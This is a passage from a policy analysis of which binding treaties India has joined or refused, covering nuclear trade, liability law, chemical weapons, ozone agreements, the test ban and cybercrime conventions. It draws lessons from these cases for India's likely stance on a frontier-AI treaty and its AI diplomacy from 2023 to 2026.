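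None of them is a foreign reactor that needed the waiver. The first such reactors will be four more Russian units at Kudankulam, which Russia and India began building between 2017 and 2021. These probably needed the waiver, since the 1992 rule exempted only contracts that suppliers had already signed.

The only American reactors in India are still the two at Tarapur, which date from 1969. In 2008 India planned to buy more, and it set aside a site at Kovvada on the east coast for Westinghouse. In November 2019 the government told the upper house of parliament that it would sign a contract once a viable project proposal emerged (Rajya Sabha, 2019). In March 2026 the Department of Atomic Energy said that talks on the proposal were continuing.

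India easily found governments willing to sign civil nuclear agreements. By March 2010 it had agreements with France, the United States, Russia, Namibia, Mongolia and Britain, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement Regarding Nuclear Technology* (2010). Canada, Argentina, Kazakhstan and South Korea had signed by 2016, and Australia and Japan have also signed. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2011 that the waiver had left nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments. Sales also depended on whether companies were willing to make them.

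### The liability act of 2010 and its repeal

Liability gave American companies a specific reason to hold back. In most countries with nuclear power, the operator of a plant is liable for an accident whatever its cause. Victims can't sue the company that built the reactor, so it can set a price without allowing for a catastrophe decades later.

India's parliament departed from that rule in August 2010. Under the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, the operator still paid victims first, up to 15 billion rupees, and the state paid beyond that up to a ceiling. But section 17(b) let the operator recover its money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident. Section 46 left other laws in force, and suppliers feared that victims could sue them directly under those laws. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls the result "open ended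 liability" and a key reason foreign reactor companies stayed away.

Parliament had in mind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. In June 2010, two months before the vote, a court gave seven former Indian managers of the plant two-year sentences, which caused public outrage. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, and the Left resisted American pressure to dilute the clauses, according to South First's opinion article *Modi’s SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*. Manmohan Singh's government, which had survived the confidence vote over the deal two years earlier, could not get the liability law that American suppliers wanted.

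The next government, led by the BJP, first tried to reassure suppliers without changing the law. In 2015 it set up an insurance pool and argued that section 17(b) let operators seek recovery but didn't require it. This was not enough. In April 2026 the government conceded in the Department of Atomic Energy's *भारत-अमेरिका परमाणु समझौते का प्रभाव* (2026) that the two sections did not fit the international framework, and said liability questions had delayed contracts for Kovvada and for a French plant at Jaitapur.

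The act was not the only obstacle. Russia began building four reactors while the act was in force, perhaps because a state-owned supplier can accept risks that a private one won't. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after heavy losses on reactors in the United States. In May of that year the Indian cabinet approved ten reactors of Indian design, which the World Nuclear Association sees as a sign of lower expectations for Western ones.

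In December 2025 parliament replaced the act with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract says so or if someone caused the damage on purpose. The new law also ends the state's monopoly by letting private companies build and own nuclear plants. For the largest plants, it raises the operator's maximum liability to 30 billion rupees (about $320 million), according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). The state covers damage above that, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights, a unit based on major currencies. This is a little over $400 million, less than the $470 million that Union Carbide paid over Bhopal in 1989. Rathore (2026) objects in *Shared Liability* that suppliers took more care over safety when they knew they might have to pay.

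Results will take years. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). The draft rules it published in August require a foreign reactor design to be approved in its home country and already operating somewhere (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). Westinghouse's AP1000 would qualify because it operates in the United States and China. By July, the Naveen Jindal Group, an Indian conglomerate, had opened talks with Westinghouse and the French company EDF (The Pioneer, *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms*, 2026).

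### Three export-control groups and one refusal

Four groups of states coordinate most controls on exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. In November 2010 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would support India's entry into all four. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018.

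India applied to the fourth, the NSG, in May 2016. The members discussed the application in Seoul that June but did not accept it. China led the opposition. It wanted the group to agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. Press reports at the time said Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Brazil, among others, also had reservations about admitting India without such criteria. India's foreign ministry complained of procedural hurdles from "one country". Ten years later, India is still seeking support for its membership. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

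All four groups admit members by consensus, so India's record of export controls cannot explain why three accepted it and the NSG did not. China belongs only to the NSG, since the missile regime's members rejected its 2004 application. In the other three groups, India needed the consent only of friendly or indifferent governments, but a single dispute could still delay its entry. Italy blocked India from joining the missile regime in 2015, while India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen.

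Pakistan's application to the NSG, a week after India's, further complicated India's bid. Criteria that applied to all states outside the NPT might let Pakistan in as well, whereas admitting India alone would give India a veto over Pakistan's application. China, a close partner of Pakistan, had an interest in preventing that.

The 2008 waiver helped India's case in the three groups it joined by establishing it as a state others could trade with. But those groups had never strictly required NPT membership, and India had begun aligning its export controls before the waiver. American sponsorship after 2010 probably mattered at least as much as the waiver.

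### What India did with its reactors and its weapons

India kept its schedule for safeguards. It shut the CIRUS research reactor at the end of 2010 and put the last of the 14 promised reactors under inspection in 2014, the final year of the plan. It did not bring the Additional Protocol into force until July 2014.

India then put a larger share of its nuclear capacity under safeguards than the 65% promised in its separation plan. The Department of Atomic Energy counts 16 working reactors under safeguards, with 6,380 of the fleet's 8,780 megawatts, or 73%. The increase comes from the three newest 700-megawatt reactors, at Kakrapar and Rajasthan, which India could have kept outside safeguards. Access to imported fuel has worked as an incentive for India to put new reactors under safeguards.

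The eight reactors that India kept outside safeguards in 2006, which total 2,400 megawatts, are still outside them. The large breeder reactor at Kalpakkam also remains outside safeguards, and the World Nuclear Association still lists it as under construction 22 years after work began. India has continued to make plutonium for weapons, and independent estimates of its arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, an increase of six or seven a year. This steady growth is far below what Tellis calculated the eight reactors could support.

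Negotiations have not begun on the fissile material treaty that India promised to work for. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's advantage, and it cites the nuclear trade that the waiver allowed.

### Did the waiver weaken non-proliferation?

Critics of the waiver argue that it made staying in the NPT less valuable. In 1995 the treaty's members agreed that new supplies of nuclear goods should require the recipient to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities and make a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. States such as Brazil and South Africa had given up nuclear programmes or weapons and accepted those terms. India got the trade without accepting either condition.

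A second criticism is that every tonne of uranium India imports for civilian reactors frees a tonne of its own for other uses, including weapons. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), a defence institute in New Delhi, cites an official estimate that a 220-megawatt reactor needs about 45 tonnes of uranium dioxide a year. The eight Indian-designed reactors that India newly put under safeguards would therefore use about 360 tonnes a year at full power, which Indian mines no longer have to supply. The deal did free this uranium, but India already had ample uranium for weapons and could have given the military priority for domestic uranium without the deal. The extra uranium mostly made it easier for India to supply both its weapons programme and its civilian reactors.

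The critics' main example of the precedent's effect is China's sale of reactors to Pakistan. Like India, Pakistan has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, but the NSG has never granted it a waiver. In October 2008, a month after the decision on India, Pakistan announced that China would help it build two more reactors at Chashma. China told other NSG members that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 covered the reactors. It later built two much larger reactors at Karachi and began a third of that type at Chashma in 2024. The United States objected, but it was badly placed to enforce the rule on sales to Pakistan because it had just pushed through an exemption for India.

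Defenders of the deal reply that China had been supplying Pakistan since the early 1990s and had strategic reasons to continue. China's legal argument rested on older contracts, not India's waiver. Defenders add that the reactors China supplied are under safeguards, that India has kept its sensitive technology from spreading, and that inspectors now see far more of India's programme than they did in 2008. No country has left the NPT since then in the hope of similar treatment.

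The sequence of events doesn't show how much the waiver influenced China. China would probably have sold the Chashma reactors anyway, given how long it had been helping Pakistan. The Karachi reactors are harder to justify under an old agreement, and the waiver may have made that sale diplomatically easier. The damage to the NSG's rule is clearer, because the group's two most powerful members each found a way around it for a favoured country, the United States with the group's consensus and China without it.

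### Lessons for an Indian negotiator

The benefits that arrived were those that needed the fewest further decisions. Once the NSG's ban was gone, a uranium sale needed only a contract and shipping. A reactor needed land, finance, a tariff, a liability law and a solvent manufacturer, and a problem with any of these could stop it. A negotiator on AI who remembered this would value chips delivered on signature above a promise to build data centres together. India also phased in its own side of the deal, listing reactors for inspection from 2009 to 2014 as fuel contracts came in, so it could see what it was getting before it had opened all the reactors it had agreed to. Phasing in permanent obligations this way makes it less risky to accept them in return for gradual benefits.

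2008 was a better time than 2016 for India to ask for NSG membership. In 2008 the United States was pressing every member at the highest level to approve the waiver, and China chose not to oppose it alone. India settled for consultation and left membership for later, when American pressure was weaker and China was ready to refuse. India might not have gained membership in 2008 even if it had asked, and asking might have made the waiver fail, since it barely passed. But the experience gives an Indian government reason to want any seat in a new AI body written into the founding text, while India's signature still has bargaining value.

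The liability act was an obstacle created by India's own parliament. Changing it took fifteen years, and the party that did so had earlier fought to keep it strict. Trade that follows a treaty depends on Indian law, and the opposition may have a say in that law even if it had none over the treaty. Foreign AI companies would likewise look at India's rules on liability, data and copyright before offering anything that a treaty allowed but did not require them to provide.

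## Which other binding treaties India accepted or refused, and why

The 2008 deal was a special arrangement for one country, whereas an AI treaty would more likely have the same terms for every country. Among treaties of that kind, India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the protocol's Kigali Amendment. It refused the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. If the terms India insisted on in 2008 reflect a general pattern, they should help explain these choices.

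### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare any stocks they hold and destroy them at their own expense, normally within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the destruction and visit ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The suspected state may screen off unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

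India signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 January 1993 and ratified it on 2 September 1996, according to Joshi's *India and its Neighbours*. It had previously said it had no chemical weapons, but in June 1997 it declared a stockpile, which IDSA's *India and its Obligations* puts at 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard (mustard gas). By 2005, India was the only one of six countries with such weapons to have met its deadlines for destruction and inspection. It later needed a two-year extension and finished destroying its stockpile in 2009, according to Business Standard's *Use of chemical weapons must be condemned*.

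India's stated reason for supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention is that it treats members alike. The *National Statement of India* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2015) calls the treaty "non-discriminatory" and adds that "international verification is built into it". Indian delegates were still asking for non-discriminatory implementation in a statement published by the OPCW (2025). The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT had to give up chemical weapons on the same terms as India. Indian diplomats and technical experts took an active part in negotiating those terms, according to an OPCW speech published by IDSA (2015). But the treaty offered India no compensation and no extra time for being a developing country.

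India's chemical weapons were probably not worth much to it. Less than 2% of the mustard agent, about 20 tonnes, was in artillery shells. The rest was in bulk containers, so India could not have used it quickly. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, far more than India had.

India also ratified before the United States, China, Russia and Pakistan. The treaty needed only 65 ratifications to take effect, so India risked having to disarm before they did. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, expected the United States to ratify within a week or two, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). The United States did not ratify until April 1997.

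### The Montreal Protocol before and after 1990

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosols. The original text required members to halve their use of CFCs and gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years, but India stayed out.

In June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol met in London to tighten its limits, and India attended as a non-member. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told them that two newly industrialising countries outside the treaty, which could only be China and India, held over a third of humanity. He argued that such countries needed incentives and that without agreement on these "there could be no meaningful Protocol", according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Britain offered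 at least $9 million for a new fund, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

The Chinese and Indian delegations had drafted terms asking for money to cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, a grace period of about ten years, and access to technology. That August, Maneka Gandhi, the minister of state for environment, told the upper house that India's position made any switch by developing countries conditional on "adequate financial assistances" and the transfer of substitute technologies. She reported that the conference had "largely accepted" this position, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1990). She added that the government would have nothing to pay if India joined, though manufacturers and users might.

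UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) largely confirms her account. It contains four terms that mattered to India:

- A Multilateral Fund pays for "all agreed incremental costs" that developing countries face in complying.
- Their capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and on technology transfer.
- A developing country that cannot comply because this help is inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat. Until the members have met to decide what to do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it.
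- Further cuts need a majority among the developing members as well as among the others. The old rule had required the support of countries with at least half of total consumption, which favoured rich ones.

The London Amendment's operative articles link a country's obligations to the supplies it receives and provide a procedure. The later 2008 nuclear deal made this link only in a preamble.

The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. India joined on 19 June 1992, just over six months before the export ban, and accepted both the original protocol and the London Amendment that day, according to UNEP.

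The money, the trade bans and stronger evidence of ozone damage all came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to India's decision to join. Extra time to comply was clearly not enough, because the treaty had offered it since 1987. India also didn't need weaker limits, since it joined after the London meeting had replaced the 50% cut with complete elimination.

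By June 2026 the fund had approved $345.5 million for India, or about $10 million for each year of membership. India has met all its phase-out targets for ozone-depleting substances, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Ratification of Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a government announcement. Technology was harder to get than money. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian review of the treaty's first decade, judged that technology transfer appeared "largely to be a non-starter". The fund's rules could not accommodate the price of buying technology from foreign companies that wanted to protect their trade secrets. The fund also failed small firms that filled aerosol cans and wanted to switch to hydrocarbons, which are flammable, but could not afford to meet the safety standards.

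A fund like Montreal's may be hard to repeat. One major potential donor told the London meeting that other negotiations should not treat the fund as a precedent.

### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Developed countries must cut production and consumption by 70% by 2029. Developing countries have longer, and India obtained a later schedule than most, shared with Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states.

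| Step | China and most developing countries | India's group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028, or 2030 if demand grows fast enough |
| First cut (10%) | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

In PMIndia's *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government*, the government defended this schedule as leaving "sufficient room for the growth" of industries using refrigerants made in India, not as equal treatment. The baseline years matter as much as the deadlines, because India's allowance depends on its average HFC use in those years, plus an addition for an older class of refrigerants. A later baseline therefore gives a growing economy a higher limit.

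India ratified the Kigali Amendment on 27 September 2021, almost five years after it was negotiated. Earlier that year, *All Eyes on India's Plan for the Kigali Amendment*, by the American environmental group NRDC, described India as one of the last major economies to reveal its plans. The United States and China had already announced theirs. India may have been waiting for them, although it had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before either of them. In December 2026 India is still in its baseline period, and its first required cut comes sixteen years after the negotiation. Kigali is therefore evidence that India will sign a treaty with binding limits, but not yet that it will accept the burden of meeting them.

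### The test ban India proposed and then refused

India proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and in 1993 it supported the UN resolution that led to talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has no end date. A party can withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026).

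Negotiators began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. India took a large part, as its chief negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, recalled in *India and the CTBT negotiations* (2015). Two Indian diplomats helped run working groups, including one on detecting tests by their seismic waves, and India offered two seismic stations to the monitoring network.

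On 20 June 1996 Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form. She objected that it banned only explosions, so the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons in laboratories, and that it did not bind them to eliminate their arsenals. She added that "India cannot accept any restraints on its capability" if other countries would not accept a duty to disarm.

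The nuclear test ban set the same rule for every country, but the five nuclear-weapon states had already carried out more than 2,000 tests between them, and India had carried out one. They would have kept what they had learned, and India could not have caught up. A halt to frontier AI would likewise favour the countries already ahead.

Another dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear power or research reactors, including India. Britain, China and Russia wanted to ensure that the ban covered India, Israel and Pakistan. In the Lok Sabha's *Statement Re* (1996), Foreign Minister I.K. Gujral told parliament that this formula appeared on 28 June. By then India had announced its refusal and withdrawn its monitoring stations. Ghose had warned against the idea on 20 June, so India knew it was being considered, but Gujral's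 dates suggest that it was not the main cause of the refusal.

The clause made India more hostile. Shah said it contained "an element of implied coercion" and gave 44 countries "an unwanted veto", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). India proposed copying the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention instead, which would have let the test ban take effect without India. The other negotiators refused, and in August India blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India against. If India's proposal was sincere, India would have tolerated a ban among other countries, and it blocked this one because the clause made its consent essential.

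The treaty is still not in force. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required, according to the CTBTO's *Report of the Conference* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the other nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. India's ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force, because the other eight must also ratify.

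Nobody offered India much in return for signing. Shah said he had seen a statement by President Bill Clinton about helping with India's security concerns, but the treaty contained no such guarantee.

It is uncertain whether better terms would have changed India's decision. Ghose later thought Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had probably joined the talks to gain time for a nuclear test. She also wrote that many officials feared being trapped in a treaty that would close India's nuclear option. Yet she called the lack of a disarmament commitment "perhaps the major reason" for the refusal. *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by a Bangladeshi research institute, attributes the decision to the "politics of national security and survival".

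Indian accounts of the disarmament demand also differ. Shah said in August 1996 that India had asked only for a commitment in the preamble, with no date. Ghose remembered seeking a time-bound commitment in one of the main articles. India tested nuclear weapons 20 months after the vote, under a different government. The security motive therefore looks stronger than the disarmament motive, although the five nuclear powers never checked India's sincerity by offering what it asked for.

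### The Budapest Convention and its UN rival

India has no status under the Budapest Convention on computer crime, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in 2001. Countries outside Europe can join if the members invite them. Members align their computer crime laws, give investigators powers to collect electronic evidence, and help each other with evidence and extradition, according to the Council's *Benefits of acceding*.

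Indian officials have attributed their refusal to join the Budapest Convention to a preference for working through the UN. "We have followed the multilateral process under the UN", one told parliament's Committee on External Affairs in testimony the committee published in 2021. The Weekend Leader's *India can't be guest member of EU Budapest Convention* (2018) reported that Gulshan Rai, then the national cyber security coordinator, complained that Europeans were asking India to join but would not "clarify the concept".

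EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, lists more specific Indian objections to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. India considered the convention discriminatory because the Council of Europe drafted it without India. It also objected to Article 32(b), which lets investigators in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Finally, India considered the convention's promises of legal assistance too weak.

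Kovacs writes in *India and the Budapest Convention* that India is right to say it had no part in drafting the convention, but she thinks observers have had reason to be baffled by the complaint. India had already brought its own law largely into line with the convention, so it presumably had few objections to most of the content. The most likely exception is cross-border investigation. In *Tanmay asked*, an answer to a reader's question about India's hesitation, Samuel points to the articles that provide for it.

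India voted for a Russian-sponsored resolution to create a separate UN treaty and spent five years negotiating the text. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in October 2025. On 14 September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* reported 82 signatures and three ratifications, but India had neither signed nor ratified. Mondaq's *United Nations Hanoi Convention against Cybercrime*, a legal commentary, suggests the treaty may conflict with India's data protection standards and a Supreme Court judgment on privacy.

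Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar signed the UN cybercrime convention eleven days later. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention* (2026) quotes his explanation that it "strengthens international cooperation for a safer digital future". According to UNODC, the UN's crime office, the convention needs 40 parties to take effect, so it does not bind India yet.

The UN and Budapest cybercrime conventions cover similar subjects, and India signed the UN convention, which it had helped to write. But the UN convention has no equivalent of Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, so India may also have preferred its content.

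### Comparing the cases

The table includes the UN cybercrime convention as a sixth case, although India has only signed it. "Core security programme" here means a military capability that the government considers essential.

| Treaty | India's decision | Equal rules | Money or technology | Longer timetable | Part in drafting | Effect on a core security programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Joined, 1996 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Little |
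| Montreal Protocol with London Amendment | Joined, 1992 | No, easier for India | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1990 | None |
| Kigali Amendment | Joined, 2021 | No, easier for India | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Refused, 1996 | On paper | No | No | Yes | Large |
| Budapest Convention | Never joined | Yes | Mainly training | No | No | Little |
| UN cybercrime convention | Signed, 2026 | Yes | Mainly training | No | Yes | Little |

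No single feature separates the treaties India joined from those it refused, but two come equally close. One is whether India helped write the treaty. It helped write all three agreements it joined, but also the test ban, which it refused. The other is whether the treaty spared India's core security programmes. The only exception is the Budapest Convention, which India stayed out of even though it threatened no weapons programme.

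Indian governments seem to reject rules that preserve another country's lead. Indian diplomats often invoke equal rules, but whether a treaty has them is a poor guide to whether India will accept it. Both ozone agreements are more lenient toward India than toward richer countries, and India negotiated hard for that. India called the test ban discriminatory even though it imposed the same rule on everyone.

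Of the treaties in the table, only the two ozone agreements, which limited industry, offered money and extra time. India gave up its chemical weapons without either. Because every treaty in the table offered both or neither, only the history of the Montreal Protocol helps to separate their effects. India refused to join when it was offered only extra time, and joined when money was added.

Two conditions together fit every case: India helped draft the treaty, and the treaty left its core security programmes alone. This fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five yes-or-no features produce 40 possible pairs of conditions, and with so few cases one pair was likely to match by chance. Judging what counts as core is also partly circular, since India's willingness to destroy its mustard gas is one reason to think the gas was not essential. The gas India kept in containers is better evidence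 that it was not essential, because a country that relied on the weapon would have loaded more of it into shells.

Cases outside the table are a fairer test. The NPT fits the pattern, because India sat on the committee that negotiated it and joining would have ended India's option to build nuclear weapons. The 2008 deal also fits, since India helped write it and it spared India's weapons. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, does not fit. India took part in the 1998 conference that wrote it and had no weapons programme at stake, but abstained in the vote and never signed. One of its main objections was to the powers that the statute gave the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. Special privileges for those five states can apparently deter India from joining a treaty even when the treaty doesn't threaten its weapons.

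The decisions span more than thirty years and several governments, so changes of leader could explain some of the differences. They cannot explain the sharpest contrast, because the same coalition government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and voted against the test ban eight days later.

The chemical weapons case shows that India has no fixed objection to foreign inspectors at military sites, since it admitted them to a stockpile that it had previously denied having. Ghose did not list inspection among her reasons for rejecting the test ban either. India's willingness to be inspected may not depend on equal treatment. It ratified the chemical treaty before its main rivals had, and in 2008 it accepted permanent inspection of civil reactors, which the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept. In both cases the inspectors saw only what India had decided to give up or was content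 to show. If AI follows the same pattern, India's decision on data centre inspections would depend more on what work it does in the buildings than on whether other countries accept inspections.

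## What India has signed, refused and said about AI since 2023

Nobody has yet offered India a treaty that limits frontier AI, so it has not had to decide on one as it did on chemical weapons and nuclear testing. For three years it has instead responded to declarations, UN resolutions and invitations to join groups. Almost all of these are voluntary, and none would stop a company from training a model. India's responses are therefore better evidence of which partners and wording it prefers than of what it would accept as law.

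### The record from Bletchley to Bridgetown

The table starts with the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Date | Text or body | Binding? | Limits frontier development? | What India did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | No | Signed |
| Dec 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | No | No | Voted against |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | No | No | Not a signatory |
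| May 2024 | Seoul statement, by ministers | No | No, but promises work on risk thresholds | Signed |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes | No | Not an original signatory |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | No | Co-chaired the summit |
| Dec 2025 | UN Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | No | No | Reportedly abstained |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | No | No | Hosted and signed |
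| Feb 2026 | Pax Silica | No | No | Joined |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | No | No | Took part |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organisation | On members only | No | Did not join |
| Sept 2026 | BRICS declaration | No | No | Hosted and signed |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | Asks for mandatory testing before release | Not on the published list |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Call | No | No | Not among the first six countries |
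| 15 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | No | No | Signed |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Bridgetown Call | No | No | Unknown: no published list found |

The only treaty on the list comes from the Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention. The treaty requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit the size of the models they can train. India had no part in drafting it, and has complained that it had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention either.

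### From Bletchley to Paris

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI carried serious risks and that they should cooperate on safety. India signed alongside the United States and China, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. India's junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told the summit that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on the internet and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

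A few months later, in an advisory of 1 March 2024, his ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Industry objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement. So the Indian government has no fixed objection to approving models before release, at least when it does the approving.

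Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission from the leaders' declaration issued in Seoul in May 2024. India probably didn't refuse to sign, as it seems few countries were invited. Only ten countries and the EU signed, including all seven G7 members. The next day, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a longer statement by ministers. The signatories agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight.

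The ministers' statement is the closest India has come to endorsing a limit on frontier AI. The governments agreed to work out what that limit might be, but none committed to stopping a developer who exceeded it.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The British government wanted more on national security and global governance, while US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech there. The summit's themes had moved towards sustainability, inclusion and access to AI, which suited India. In June 2026 Macron still presented India and France as partners in "cooperative AI and open models for the greater good", according to Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026).

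By then the Indian IT ministry had changed its tone. Its national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. The guidelines concern domestic policy, and a government can prefer light rules at home while accepting a treaty aimed at a handful of foreign laboratories. Still, an Indian official defending a cap on training would have to explain how it fits with "Innovation over Restraint".

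### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and renamed it the AI Impact Summit. According to one of the Carnegie India essays, 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed its declaration. That makes 94 endorsers, more than three times as many as at Bletchley. Another of the essays gives a less precise count of "over ninety-two countries and international organizations".

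The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi declaration after declining to sign the one in Paris, and China and Russia signed too. Getting such a wide range of countries to sign meant keeping the demands few. Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summits' declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi text refers instead to "secure and trusted" AI, and favours voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation.

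Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, separately promised at the summit to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models and to test the models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Neither promise limits how powerful a model they may build. Twenty-five countries and organisations backed another voluntary framework, a charter on spreading access to AI resources.

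India was the host, so this declaration should be good evidence of what it wants from AI diplomacy, but the lack of any restraint in it may reflect American preferences as much as Indian ones. The omission is consistent with the guidelines India's IT ministry had issued three months earlier. However, India also wanted the United States to sign, a year after Washington had rejected a milder document in Paris, and stronger language on safety might have lost India its most important signature.

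One of the summit's seven working groups, on safe and trusted AI, proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared set of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South, for which India often claims to speak. The Carnegie India essays take this as a sign that India remains committed to safety. If so, the commitment is to helping countries check the AI they use, which would not require anyone to slow AI development.

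### American supply chains, Chinese governance

India joined Pax Silica during the same summit. The United States had announced the group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs that AI depends on. The group's value to India came into question in June, when a US order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* that Indian officials said Washington had promised that access to AI would continue.

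On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting. The Indian Awaaz's *India, U.S. and other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, affirmed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and set out a common view of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive.

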